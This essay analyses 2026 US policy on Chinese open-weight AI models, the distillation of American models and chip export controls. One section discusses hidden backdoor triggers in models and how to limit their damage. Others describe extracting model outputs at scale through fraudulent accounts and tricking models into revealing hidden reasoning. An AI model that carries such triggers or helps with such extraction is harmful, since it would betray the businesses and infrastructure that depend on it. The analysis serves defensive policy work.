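The other side organised quickly. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models lower costs, prevent lock-in to one supplier, and let outsiders find security flaws. It concedes that open weights carry real risks, partly because modified versions are hard to trace. It asks the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

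Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter never mentions China or Moonshot. That made it easier to sign, because a company could endorse the general case for open weights without having to defend Kimi in front of Congress.

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that the signatories acted mainly on principle. OpenAI and Anthropic buy many of Nvidia's chips but want to rely less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own, so companies that run open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Replit builds products on other firms' models and wants those models to be cheaper. Its president, Michele Catasta, said openly that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

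Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the same letter with a longer list of names, lists more than 270 companies and organisations that had signed by August 3. Two of the later signatories had a direct interest in Chinese models. DoorDash was using them, and SpaceX bought Anysphere.

OpenAI wasn't among the original 25 signatories and joined over the following weekend, about a week after Ball's post. The day before the letter came out, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared letting the government decide which models companies may offer, having just had to work closely with officials before releasing one of its own. That would be a good commercial reason to oppose a ban that would help OpenAI in the short run. Or the company may simply not have wanted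 to be seen standing alone with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement on July 27, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. American businesses' use of Chinese models does not affect that risk. The most dangerous model might even be one that China trains in secret and never releases.

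Amodei also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but he thought a ban on business use would do nothing to stop them, because the attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Anthropic conceded in the same statement that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition".

This is useful evidence because Anthropic would be one of the main beneficiaries of a ban. It was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public. A company in that position would usually have little reason to call a ban useless unless it believed it. But Amodei was writing after days of accusations that Anthropic wanted to protect its business, and much of the industry had already come out against a ban, so the statement probably did the company less harm than it would have a month earlier.

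Amodei disagreed with the letter on whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Someone with a capable enough model might be able to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing a defence could take years. Amodei wanted tests to settle such questions and backed three other policies:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- stopping large-scale distillation;
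- requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Anthropic could benefit from chip controls, which slow down its Chinese competitors, and from limits on distillation, which protect its own product. It could also benefit from mandatory tests, which would be harder on open models if passing them required safeguards that users can't remove. But the tests would also apply to Anthropic's models, and they would exempt weaker models built by startups and universities. They would also address the danger Amodei describes much better than a ban on business use would.

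### What is known about private lobbying

Public statements don't show what the closed labs said in private. The source who told Axios about most of the 2025 drafts also said that every three to five months, leading labs "or their allies" brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

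Anthropic declined to comment to the *Times*. In its statement, Anthropic denies that it ever advocated a ban on open weights. This denial doesn't contradict a report that it sought restrictions, because Anthropic openly supports measures against Chinese companies that distil American models. The denial does contradict the Axios source, if that source meant Anthropic itself and not an ally.

OpenAI's answer was less direct. A spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The company hadn't explained how that framework would treat open models. OpenAI also needs to explain its 2025 submission, which is better evidence than anything an unnamed source has said about either lab.

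The *Times* spoke to more than half a dozen officials, so its account is stronger than one from a single source. But none of them gave their name, and some came from industry, where many companies were fighting the closed labs. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright. The labs probably asked for some restrictions on Chinese companies, but the public evidence that Anthropic asked for a ban on open models is weak.

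### From a ban to disclosure

In early August the White House finished a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, concluded that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

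Congress worked on both promotion and restriction. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes legislation from September that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, covers two stricter proposals that were pending in mid-October:

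- The China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies, along with any software that relies on them.
- A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and models substantially derived from theirs.

The House committees' report followed in November with 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones. The committees want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for tracing where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" and systematic testing of Chinese models. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. None of the recommendations Smalley lists would stop an ordinary company from using Qwen to answer its customers.

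Two days before the committees published, Reuters reported that officials were considering disclosure requirements for companies like Airbnb. Three unnamed sources told Reuters the aim was to discourage the use of Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the idea.

By December 2026, the US government had barred DeepSeek from most federal systems but had not imposed a general restriction on private use of Chinese models. The disclosure duty was still only under discussion. Companies nevertheless had good reason to expect trouble if they relied on Chinese models, so the government had created much of the "regulatory risk" that Ball wrote about, whether or not anyone planned it.

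### Narrower answers to hidden behaviour and withdrawal

Amodei's concession leaves the argument about dependence unsettled. A ban on business use would miss criminals, but it would reach the legitimate businesses that might become dependent. However, it would make American companies give up their Chinese models now to spare them the risk of losing future versions. DoorDash would have to start its six-month replacement even if China never cut anyone off. A long transition period would reduce the disruption, though companies would still lose the cheaper model.

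Companies can prepare for withdrawal much more cheaply. They can keep copies of the weights and the software that runs them, check the licence before they build on a model, and regularly test whether a second model could replace it. The government can help by paying for good American open models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined whether American strategy leaves companies choosing between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. A competitive American alternative would solve most of that problem without a ban. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in one possible supplier, Reflection AI.

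Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with because testing cannot prove that a model has no secret trigger, but a company can still limit what the model can do. If Qwen summarises support calls and has no access to payments or passwords, a trigger could produce bad summaries but not much else. An agent that writes code for a power company's control system could do far more damage, so it makes sense to keep a model out of that job unless there is good reason to trust its developer.

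The developer's nationality matters for deliberate triggers in a way it doesn't for hacking skill. A deliberate trigger requires a developer who is willing to insert it or can be forced to, and Beijing has both the power to force Chinese companies and a motive to sabotage American infrastructure. A rule based on a model's origin is therefore easier to defend for a few sensitive uses than for the whole market.

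A bill of materials, which lists the parts of a product, would help with both problems. A buyer could learn that a coding tool contains a version of Kimi and decide whether that matters. If researchers later found a trigger in Kimi, the buyer would know which products to check.

### A ban, a procurement rule and a disclosure duty

The five questions give different results for the three measures that officials and lawmakers have discussed most.

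| Question | Ban on private use | Federal procurement rule | Disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Little evidence of serious dependence or sabotage | The same evidence, but a buyer needs less | Good evidence that customers can't always tell which model they use |
| Reach | Businesses, but not attackers | Government systems and contractors' products | Informs customers but doesn't make a model safer |
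| Equal treatment | Poor, since harmless uses are banned too | Defensible for sensitive work | Poor if it covers only Chinese models |
| Narrower means | Testing, backups and limits on sensitive uses | Limits by task instead of by supplier | A bill of materials for buyers |
| Who gains | Closed labs and American open-weight developers | The same firms, mostly through federal sales | American developers, through their competitors' reputation |

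A ban is the weakest option. Its supporters would need to show that many American companies depend on Chinese models so heavily that they can't protect themselves, and the best-documented cases suggest otherwise. A ban would also remove models that defenders may need, like the one Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in.

Better evidence could change this assessment. If investigators found a deliberate trigger in one widely used Chinese model, that would justify banning it immediately and being much more suspicious of the rest.

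A procurement rule is easier to justify, since the government is choosing its own suppliers and a hidden trigger in a military system could kill people. The strongest version would cover Pentagon systems and control systems for infrastructure such as power grids. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that utilities will ignore security to save money. If he is right, critical infrastructure needs a rule because the public would bear much of the damage from a utility's bad choice.

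The FIREWALL Act is broader than this argument supports. A company that sells scheduling software to a federal agency could lose the contract because the software relies on Qwen, even if it handles nothing secret. Many software companies would rather drop Chinese models altogether than maintain a separate version for the government, so a procurement rule this broad could have some of the effect of a ban.

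The disclosure duty that Reuters described would do little for security, though it sounds mildest. A notice on Airbnb's website that it uses Qwen would mostly tell guests that the company uses a Chinese model, not where the model runs, what it can access or whether anyone has tested it. A duty to tell buyers which models a product contains, from whatever country, would give them information they can act on. It would also have made Anysphere reveal where Composer 2 came from, without singling out the company's Chinese supplier.

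## Copying American models through distillation

In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions. Officials said that Moonshot had copied an American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. Their complaint was about this copying, not about American firms depending on Kimi K3. Copying mainly hurts Anthropic's business, and companies normally go to court over that kind of harm. Officials treat it as a security matter because they think it helps China catch up with fewer chips and gives its military the copied abilities.

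### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, to a stronger model, called the teacher. The developer collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar text. It never obtains the teacher's weights. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training language models, distinguishes this everyday meaning of distillation from an older technical one, in which the student learns the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Closed labs rarely show customers all of those probabilities, so the current disputes are about training on text.

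The answers are more useful if they include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, so many American labs hide it. But according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it. A teacher can also write new exercises, remove errors from training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which the student learns by trial and error.

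The amounts of text are modest by the standards of AI training. OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset for teaching models to reason, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. But Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes training on such answers as only the start of a long process. Reinforcement learning contributes a growing share of a model's ability, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert has some stake in the matter, having helped build the open Olmo models, which are partly distilled from other models.

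### Which law covers which conduct

Arguments about distillation often run together four kinds of conduct that the law treats differently.

| Conduct | Example | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed use | A business customer uses OpenAI's own tools to train a custom version of its models | The contract allows it |
| Breach of terms | A customer with a genuine account uses the answers to build a competing model | Contract law |
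| Fraudulent access | A lab uses false identities to get round a ban on customers in China | Wire fraud law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Theft of trade secrets | A spy takes the weights, or perhaps a lab tricks a model into revealing its hidden reasoning | The Economic Espionage Act and civil trade-secret law |

Developers often breach AI labs' terms against building competing models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that labs have largely not enforced these bans, and that most startups and research groups have probably distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly." Lambert would call what the Chinese labs did "jailbreaking or abuse", because he objects to how they got the answers.

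Fraudulent access is also the easiest part to fit into existing criminal law. It is an open question whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, and several AI experts quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted. A lab could therefore have a good fraud case but a poor intellectual property case about the same answers.

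### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, three American labs reported copying of their models. OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to bypass its access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google described similar attempts on Gemini but didn't name the companies behind them.

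The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese lab MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

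The government took up the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns". On July 22 Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5, which a State Department official called a "heist". Researchers complained that nobody had published evidence for the claim about Fable.

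The fullest official statement came on September 8, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is separate from CAISI, which tests models. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

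It matters that intelligence agencies endorsed the charge, since they can see things that the labs can't. But their account lists companies, dates and models without the supporting records, and some of the details are inconsistent. They wrote that DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5, which came out that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain why the period extends past R1's release, but not why the list includes models released after the period ended. The list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone may download, so Moonshot could train on its outputs without fraud. These look like careless errors rather than signs that the whole charge is false, but a court or an independent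 reviewer would probably have caught them.

### Did Moonshot have time to copy Fable 5?

Moonshot denies distilling Kimi K3 from other models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked on X that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on July 1 and Kimi K3 launched on July 15.

The blogger ignacyr, in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, puts the gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 at 37 days, which is right counting from Fable 5's first launch on June 9. But Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on June 12, after the export-control letter, and brought it back on July 1, so the public could use it for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out.

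A lab could collect many answers in 18 days, as MiniMax's quick change of target suggests, but it would have had very little time to build a model on them. Lambert concluded from the dates that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" for Kimi K3. Moonshot might have added a late round of training on Fable's answers, so the agencies could be right that it extracted "significant" Fable 5 data, even if the data barely improved Kimi K3.

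The dates don't rule out that Moonshot copied older models. In February, Anthropic had reported 3.4 million exchanges between Moonshot and earlier versions of Claude, which left Moonshot plenty of time to use them. Kratsios would have had a stronger case if he had accused Moonshot of copying those versions.

### What account and traffic data can prove

A lab can look at what a customer asks, who pays, where the requests come from and how they change over time. A single request to act as an expert data analyst proves nothing, but tens of thousands of variations on it, from hundreds of accounts with shared payment methods, are good evidence that somebody is collecting training data.

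It is harder to show who is doing the distilling, because many requests from China pass through "transfer stations", services that resell access and disguise where a query came from. Lawfare reports that their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI labs. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary traffic. Anthropic's matches to named researchers are therefore much better evidence of who is responsible than the number of accounts. Even traffic from a lab's own staff may not be distillation. The agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software work.

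None of these records show how much the student model improved. CNAS explains that measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders have neither the original model nor the data.

CNAS falls back on the volume of data, citing an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It argues that even a share of this would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers used to train R1. But the companies' shares were very unequal. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Moonshot would have collected 32 billion to 85 billion tokens, well above the R1 figure, but DeepSeek only about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion, which is below it.

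CNAS also argues that copying would be a "remarkable strategic error" for these companies if it didn't pay off. That is reasonable, since they went to considerable trouble, but it shows only that they expected some benefit, not that distillation was the core of their progress.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was good at general tasks but much weaker at hacking, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and so leaves few such answers to copy. But a model from a lab that hadn't worked on hacking would show the same pattern. GLM-5.3 is evidence against the stronger claims about copying, because it roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits and Z.ai had no ordinary access to that model. Z.ai may have copied general programming skill, but much of the rest probably came from practice.

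### From commercial injury to security threat

Just Security's case for sanctions and CNAS's paper make broadly the same argument: Chinese labs copy American models on a large scale, and copying lets them match those models with less computing power, which undermines the chip controls. The argument continues that the resulting abilities reach China's military and intelligence services, and that the government should therefore act even if the American labs' commercial complaints have no merit.

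There is good evidence of copying, at least by the three companies that Anthropic described. The claim about computing power is plausible but unmeasured. A teacher model running on American servers saves the student's developer some work, but Anthropic says that distilling at scale also requires advanced chips. Anthropic also attributes much of the Chinese labs' rapid progress to copying. This makes the theory hard to test, because Chinese labs falling behind would be taken as evidence that the chip controls work, and their catching up would be taken as evidence of copying. Since Anthropic supports the controls, someone else should measure how much copying contributes to the labs' progress.

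By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defences against distillation, and Chinese releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5 were running late, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Washington restricted access to overseas data centres in the same month, which makes it hard to tell how much the tighter defences contributed to the delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. This forecast suggests that computing power is a serious constraint whether or not a lab can copy American models.

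China's military uses Chinese models. Just Security cites dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek, and Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that distilled models are already used or proposed for surveillance, military operations and cyber operations. But "distilled" there can include shrinking a Chinese model to run on smaller machines, which takes nothing from an American lab. The military can also download American open-weight models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the military had built a tool on Meta's Llama.

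The effect of copying on security depends on how much sooner it gives China new abilities. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. If stopping all copying doubled that lag, China's military would get each new ability seven months later. The delay could be valuable in hacking, where defenders need time to repair their software. It would matter less for routine surveillance, which existing models can already do.

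Two further arguments are weaker. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, but users can strip the safeguards from almost any open-weight model, copied or not. Just Security argues that copying erodes the revenue behind American research, which has the same weakness as Dean Ball's argument about investment because it is the same argument. MeriTalk reports that Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, warned of campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies". Closing a gap between companies is a commercial matter unless someone shows what the country loses as a result.

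Critics also call the labs hypocritical for training their own models on other people's writing without asking. That may be a fair criticism of the companies, but it doesn't affect whether copied abilities help China's military.

### Could the trade commission handle it?

Just Security's article against a ban says that using security powers to protect a company's intellectual property is an abuse of those powers. It proposes using the International Trade Commission (ITC) instead, a federal agency that investigates unfair imports. Under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, a company can complain to the ITC that imports infringe its patents or copyrights or use its stolen trade secrets. A judge at the commission hears both sides, and the accused company's lawyers can see confidential evidence. If the complaint succeeds, the ITC can keep the product out of the country or order companies to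 stop selling it. The President has 60 days to veto the order.

An ITC case would require Anthropic to prove its claims. It would also give Moonshot a chance to respond, which Moonshot doesn't get with a security listing. The judge would presumably ask how Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5 in 18 days.

But Anthropic might lose even if Moonshot copied. It would need a legally recognised right, and both copyright and trade-secret claims over a model's answers are doubtful. The ITC may also lack power over downloads. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that digital files sent over the internet aren't "articles" that the ITC can exclude. Congress could change that, but under current law the ITC is a less suitable forum than Just Security suggests.

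Supporters of security measures can reply that trade remedies come too late. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, five days after Kratsios's accusation, whereas an ITC case usually takes well over a year. But sanctions and bans can't recall copies of published weights any more than an ITC order can. The objection is therefore a reason to stop distillation before a lab has the American model's answers, and to punish it afterwards only if punishment would deter the next attempt.

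### Account enforcement, sanctions and a ban

Labs can close suspicious accounts, verify customers and share information with cloud companies. These measures need the least evidence, because someone wrongly targeted loses an account rather than access to a market. They also target the copying directly, but they work imperfectly because transfer stations replace banned accounts within hours and cloud hosts often promise customers not to show their requests to the lab.

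Enforcement should be based on fraud, not just competition. The labs' terms forbid almost any competing model, so a lab could use the same tools against an American startup. If labs follow the agencies' advice to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers, an honest customer who is wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. Closed labs gain from these measures, and cooperation between competitors can turn into collusion. CNAS proposes government guidance that would let labs share technical signals but not prices or other sensitive commercial information.

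Sanctions on a named company need much better evidence, and most of the public evidence comes from its competitors. An independent examiner could check the labs' records in confidence. It is also doubtful that sanctions would stop distillation. BIS put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025 under its former name, Zhipu AI, but NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. One reason, according to CNAS, is that BIS had not treated answers from a hosted model as a controlled item, so American companies could still serve a listed firm. An emergency order could forbid that service, but the American company would still have to recognise a customer that connects through a transfer station.

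Acting against the transfer stations first would be narrower than sanctioning a lab and would disrupt several copiers at once. If the government does sanction a lab, Just Security recommends raising the pressure in stages and stating what the lab must do to end it. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, so a sanction should be expected to do more than delay one company's model by a few months. American labs would gain from a weaker competitor, but it would be hard to call a sanction protectionist if it required proof of fraud and applied to any company that committed it.

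A ban on the company's models is the response least related to copying. It wouldn't close any fraudulent accounts or keep Kimi K3 from China's military. It might deter copying by reducing what a lab can earn in America, but Airbnb and DoorDash pay Chinese developers nothing for the weights they use, so a ban would mostly hurt American users. It would also treat the whole model as stolen when nobody knows how much of it came from copying. The closed labs whose complaints supplied much of the evidence would benefit most clearly.

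## Chip export controls and the firms on each side

American officials worry about distillation largely because it lets Chinese labs build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. Export controls on chips are older and have divided American companies more sharply. Anthropic wants them tightened, Nvidia has lobbied to loosen them, and each company says its position would keep America ahead of China.

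### The argument for denying chips

The argument for denying China AI chips starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. Training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of AI chips, as Somala and Bye note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026). China makes too few good chips. If it can't buy them elsewhere, its labs must train weaker models or wait, and its military, which uses the labs' models, gets weaker models or gets them later.

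Dario Amodei concludes that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips", according to Anthropic's July 2026 statement. He thinks chip controls are the most direct way to stop an authoritarian government from overtaking the United States. He also expects them to hamper the training of dangerous models where American law doesn't reach.

Chips matter after training too, because they determine how many copies of a model a country can run. An army with twice as many chips can run twice as many hacking agents. Controls could therefore limit what China does with a model even if they fail to stop China from building it.

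The argument for export controls fails if Chinese labs can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or get by with fewer. It also holds only if delaying those labs is worth something, which depends on what the United States does with the extra time.

### The rules from 2022 to December 2026

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS required licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them |
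| October 2023 | BIS widened the rules to cover slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20 |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, which halted sales |
| May 2025 | BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule |
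| July and August 2025 | The administration let H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | BIS began to consider licences for the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 |
| November 2026 | BIS restricted the use of chips abroad on behalf of Chinese companies and formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule |

The November rule has been in force since the 19th. BIS says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on physical shipments. A data centre needs a licence once it provides Chinese companies with the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a large AI data centre holds. Data centres that were already providing that much have 90 days to get a licence.

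The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips may leak to China from there. But Morrison Foerster notes that it exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that a qualifying American competitor could install in Malaysia without one. BIS can probably supervise American firms more easily, but the exemption still gives them an advantage in five growing markets.

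### Who gains and who loses

Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales and could also lose it developers. After the US restricted sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Most AI programmers know Nvidia's software, but Chinese engineers who have to learn Huawei's instead may not switch back.

The American labs gain from the controls because their Chinese competitors get less computing power. The American labs may also pay less for chips if Nvidia has fewer customers. The two sides aren't completely separate, though, because Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and would share in the profits if the controls helped Anthropic.

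Even Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, benefits from the chip controls, because they keep its strongest competitor out of its home market. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it had so many customers in China. But the controls on chipmaking equipment hurt Huawei by limiting the number and quality of chips its manufacturer can produce.

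The American labs are unlikely to have captured this policy from the start. BIS issued the first rules less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Anthropic was a small startup without a product on sale. The labs may have had more influence on later decisions, but when Anthropic asked the government in April 2025 to keep and strengthen the diffusion rule, the government dropped it a month later.

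### Two arguments from national security

Jensen Huang also makes a security argument. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the nation is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

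This argument reverses the dependence claim about Chinese models. If Chinese labs build everything on Nvidia's chips, Washington can threaten to cut them off. But the threat is only useful if Washington would sometimes carry it out, and Nvidia has opposed nearly every attempt to do so. Chinese labs would also have trained their models on the chips before any cutoff.

Anthropic's argument is more direct, because a chip that never reaches China can't be used to train anything there. Both companies would say much the same whether or not they were right, so their warnings should count for little. What matters is how much computing power China has.

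### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling any to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Microsoft supported it publicly, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November that officials from Amazon's cloud business supported it privately. Both companies buy huge numbers of chips and would have had priority over Chinese customers.

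The Senate included the proposal in its defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law after Nvidia lobbied against it. Nvidia said the proposal would solve a problem that didn't exist, because the company never deprived American customers in order to serve others.

The bill fits the denial argument poorly, because if a chip is dangerous in China, it is still dangerous there after American demand has been met. Supporters could answer that the size of the American lead matters, and that while chips are scarce, diverting one from China to the United States widens the lead both by denying it to China and by adding to the American supply. That argument is reasonable, but it would stop applying once the shortage ended.

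BIS adopted part of the idea anyway in its H200 licences, which required Nvidia to certify that American customers had enough chips and limited Chinese sales to half the number sold in the United States. By December 2026, Huang was telling the Senate that America should "always have access to the most advanced chips first".

### Selling permission to export

The payments to the US government for chip sales to China began with Nvidia's H20. In August 2025 President Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20% of its Chinese revenue from the chip and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated this down to 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

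For the H200, the administration instead charges a 25% import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States before sending them on to China so that the government can collect it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government would have collected about $600 million.

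An H200 in a Chinese data centre is just as dangerous whether or not Nvidia paid the Treasury for permission to export it. The government could compensate for the risk by spending the money on catching smugglers or repairing vulnerable software, for example, but the arrangement doesn't require it to. A high enough charge would reduce the number of chips sold, but a cap on sales would do that more reliably.

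The payment also gives the government a reason to approve sales, because refusing a licence would now lose the Treasury money. Scott Bessent suggested in August 2025 that the government might extend the H20 arrangement to other industries, which would create the same problem there.

Trump defended the H20 sales by calling the chip obsolete. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States was withholding its best chips and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. When Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, he said that Nvidia's newer chips would stay off limits and that the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers.

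The claim that the H20 was obsolete had some force, but the H200 is a much better chip. Lutnick's argument is a real security argument, but it supports selling the chips without any government charge. A 25% tariff makes Nvidia's chips more expensive compared with Huawei's, which undermines his goal of making Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The only justification for the payment is the benefit to taxpayers, which is unrelated to security.

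### How much computing power China has

The best recent evidence comes from satellite pictures of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much power the computers inside could use, and worked out from Huawei's chip sales which chips probably filled the buildings.

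The working chips at the Horinger site have an estimated computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of about 3% to 12%.

Horinger is only one site, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed it, but estimates of total chip production show a similar gap. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total, and each of Huawei's latest chips has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia B300. Huawei would therefore produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

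A shortage of good chips seems to explain China's gap with the United States in AI computing much better than a lack of buildings or electricity does. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States.

The equipment controls probably explain more of that shortage than the chip controls do. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the advanced lithography machines that print the densest chips, and Somala and Bye don't expect China to make its own until after 2030. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is the tightest limit in 2026. Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei can use, a ratio Epoch AI expects to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand.

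### Why Chinese models aren't further behind

Chinese AI models have lagged American ones by an average of only about seven months since 2023, even though China has much less computing power. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that three years of escalating controls did not open a lasting gap.

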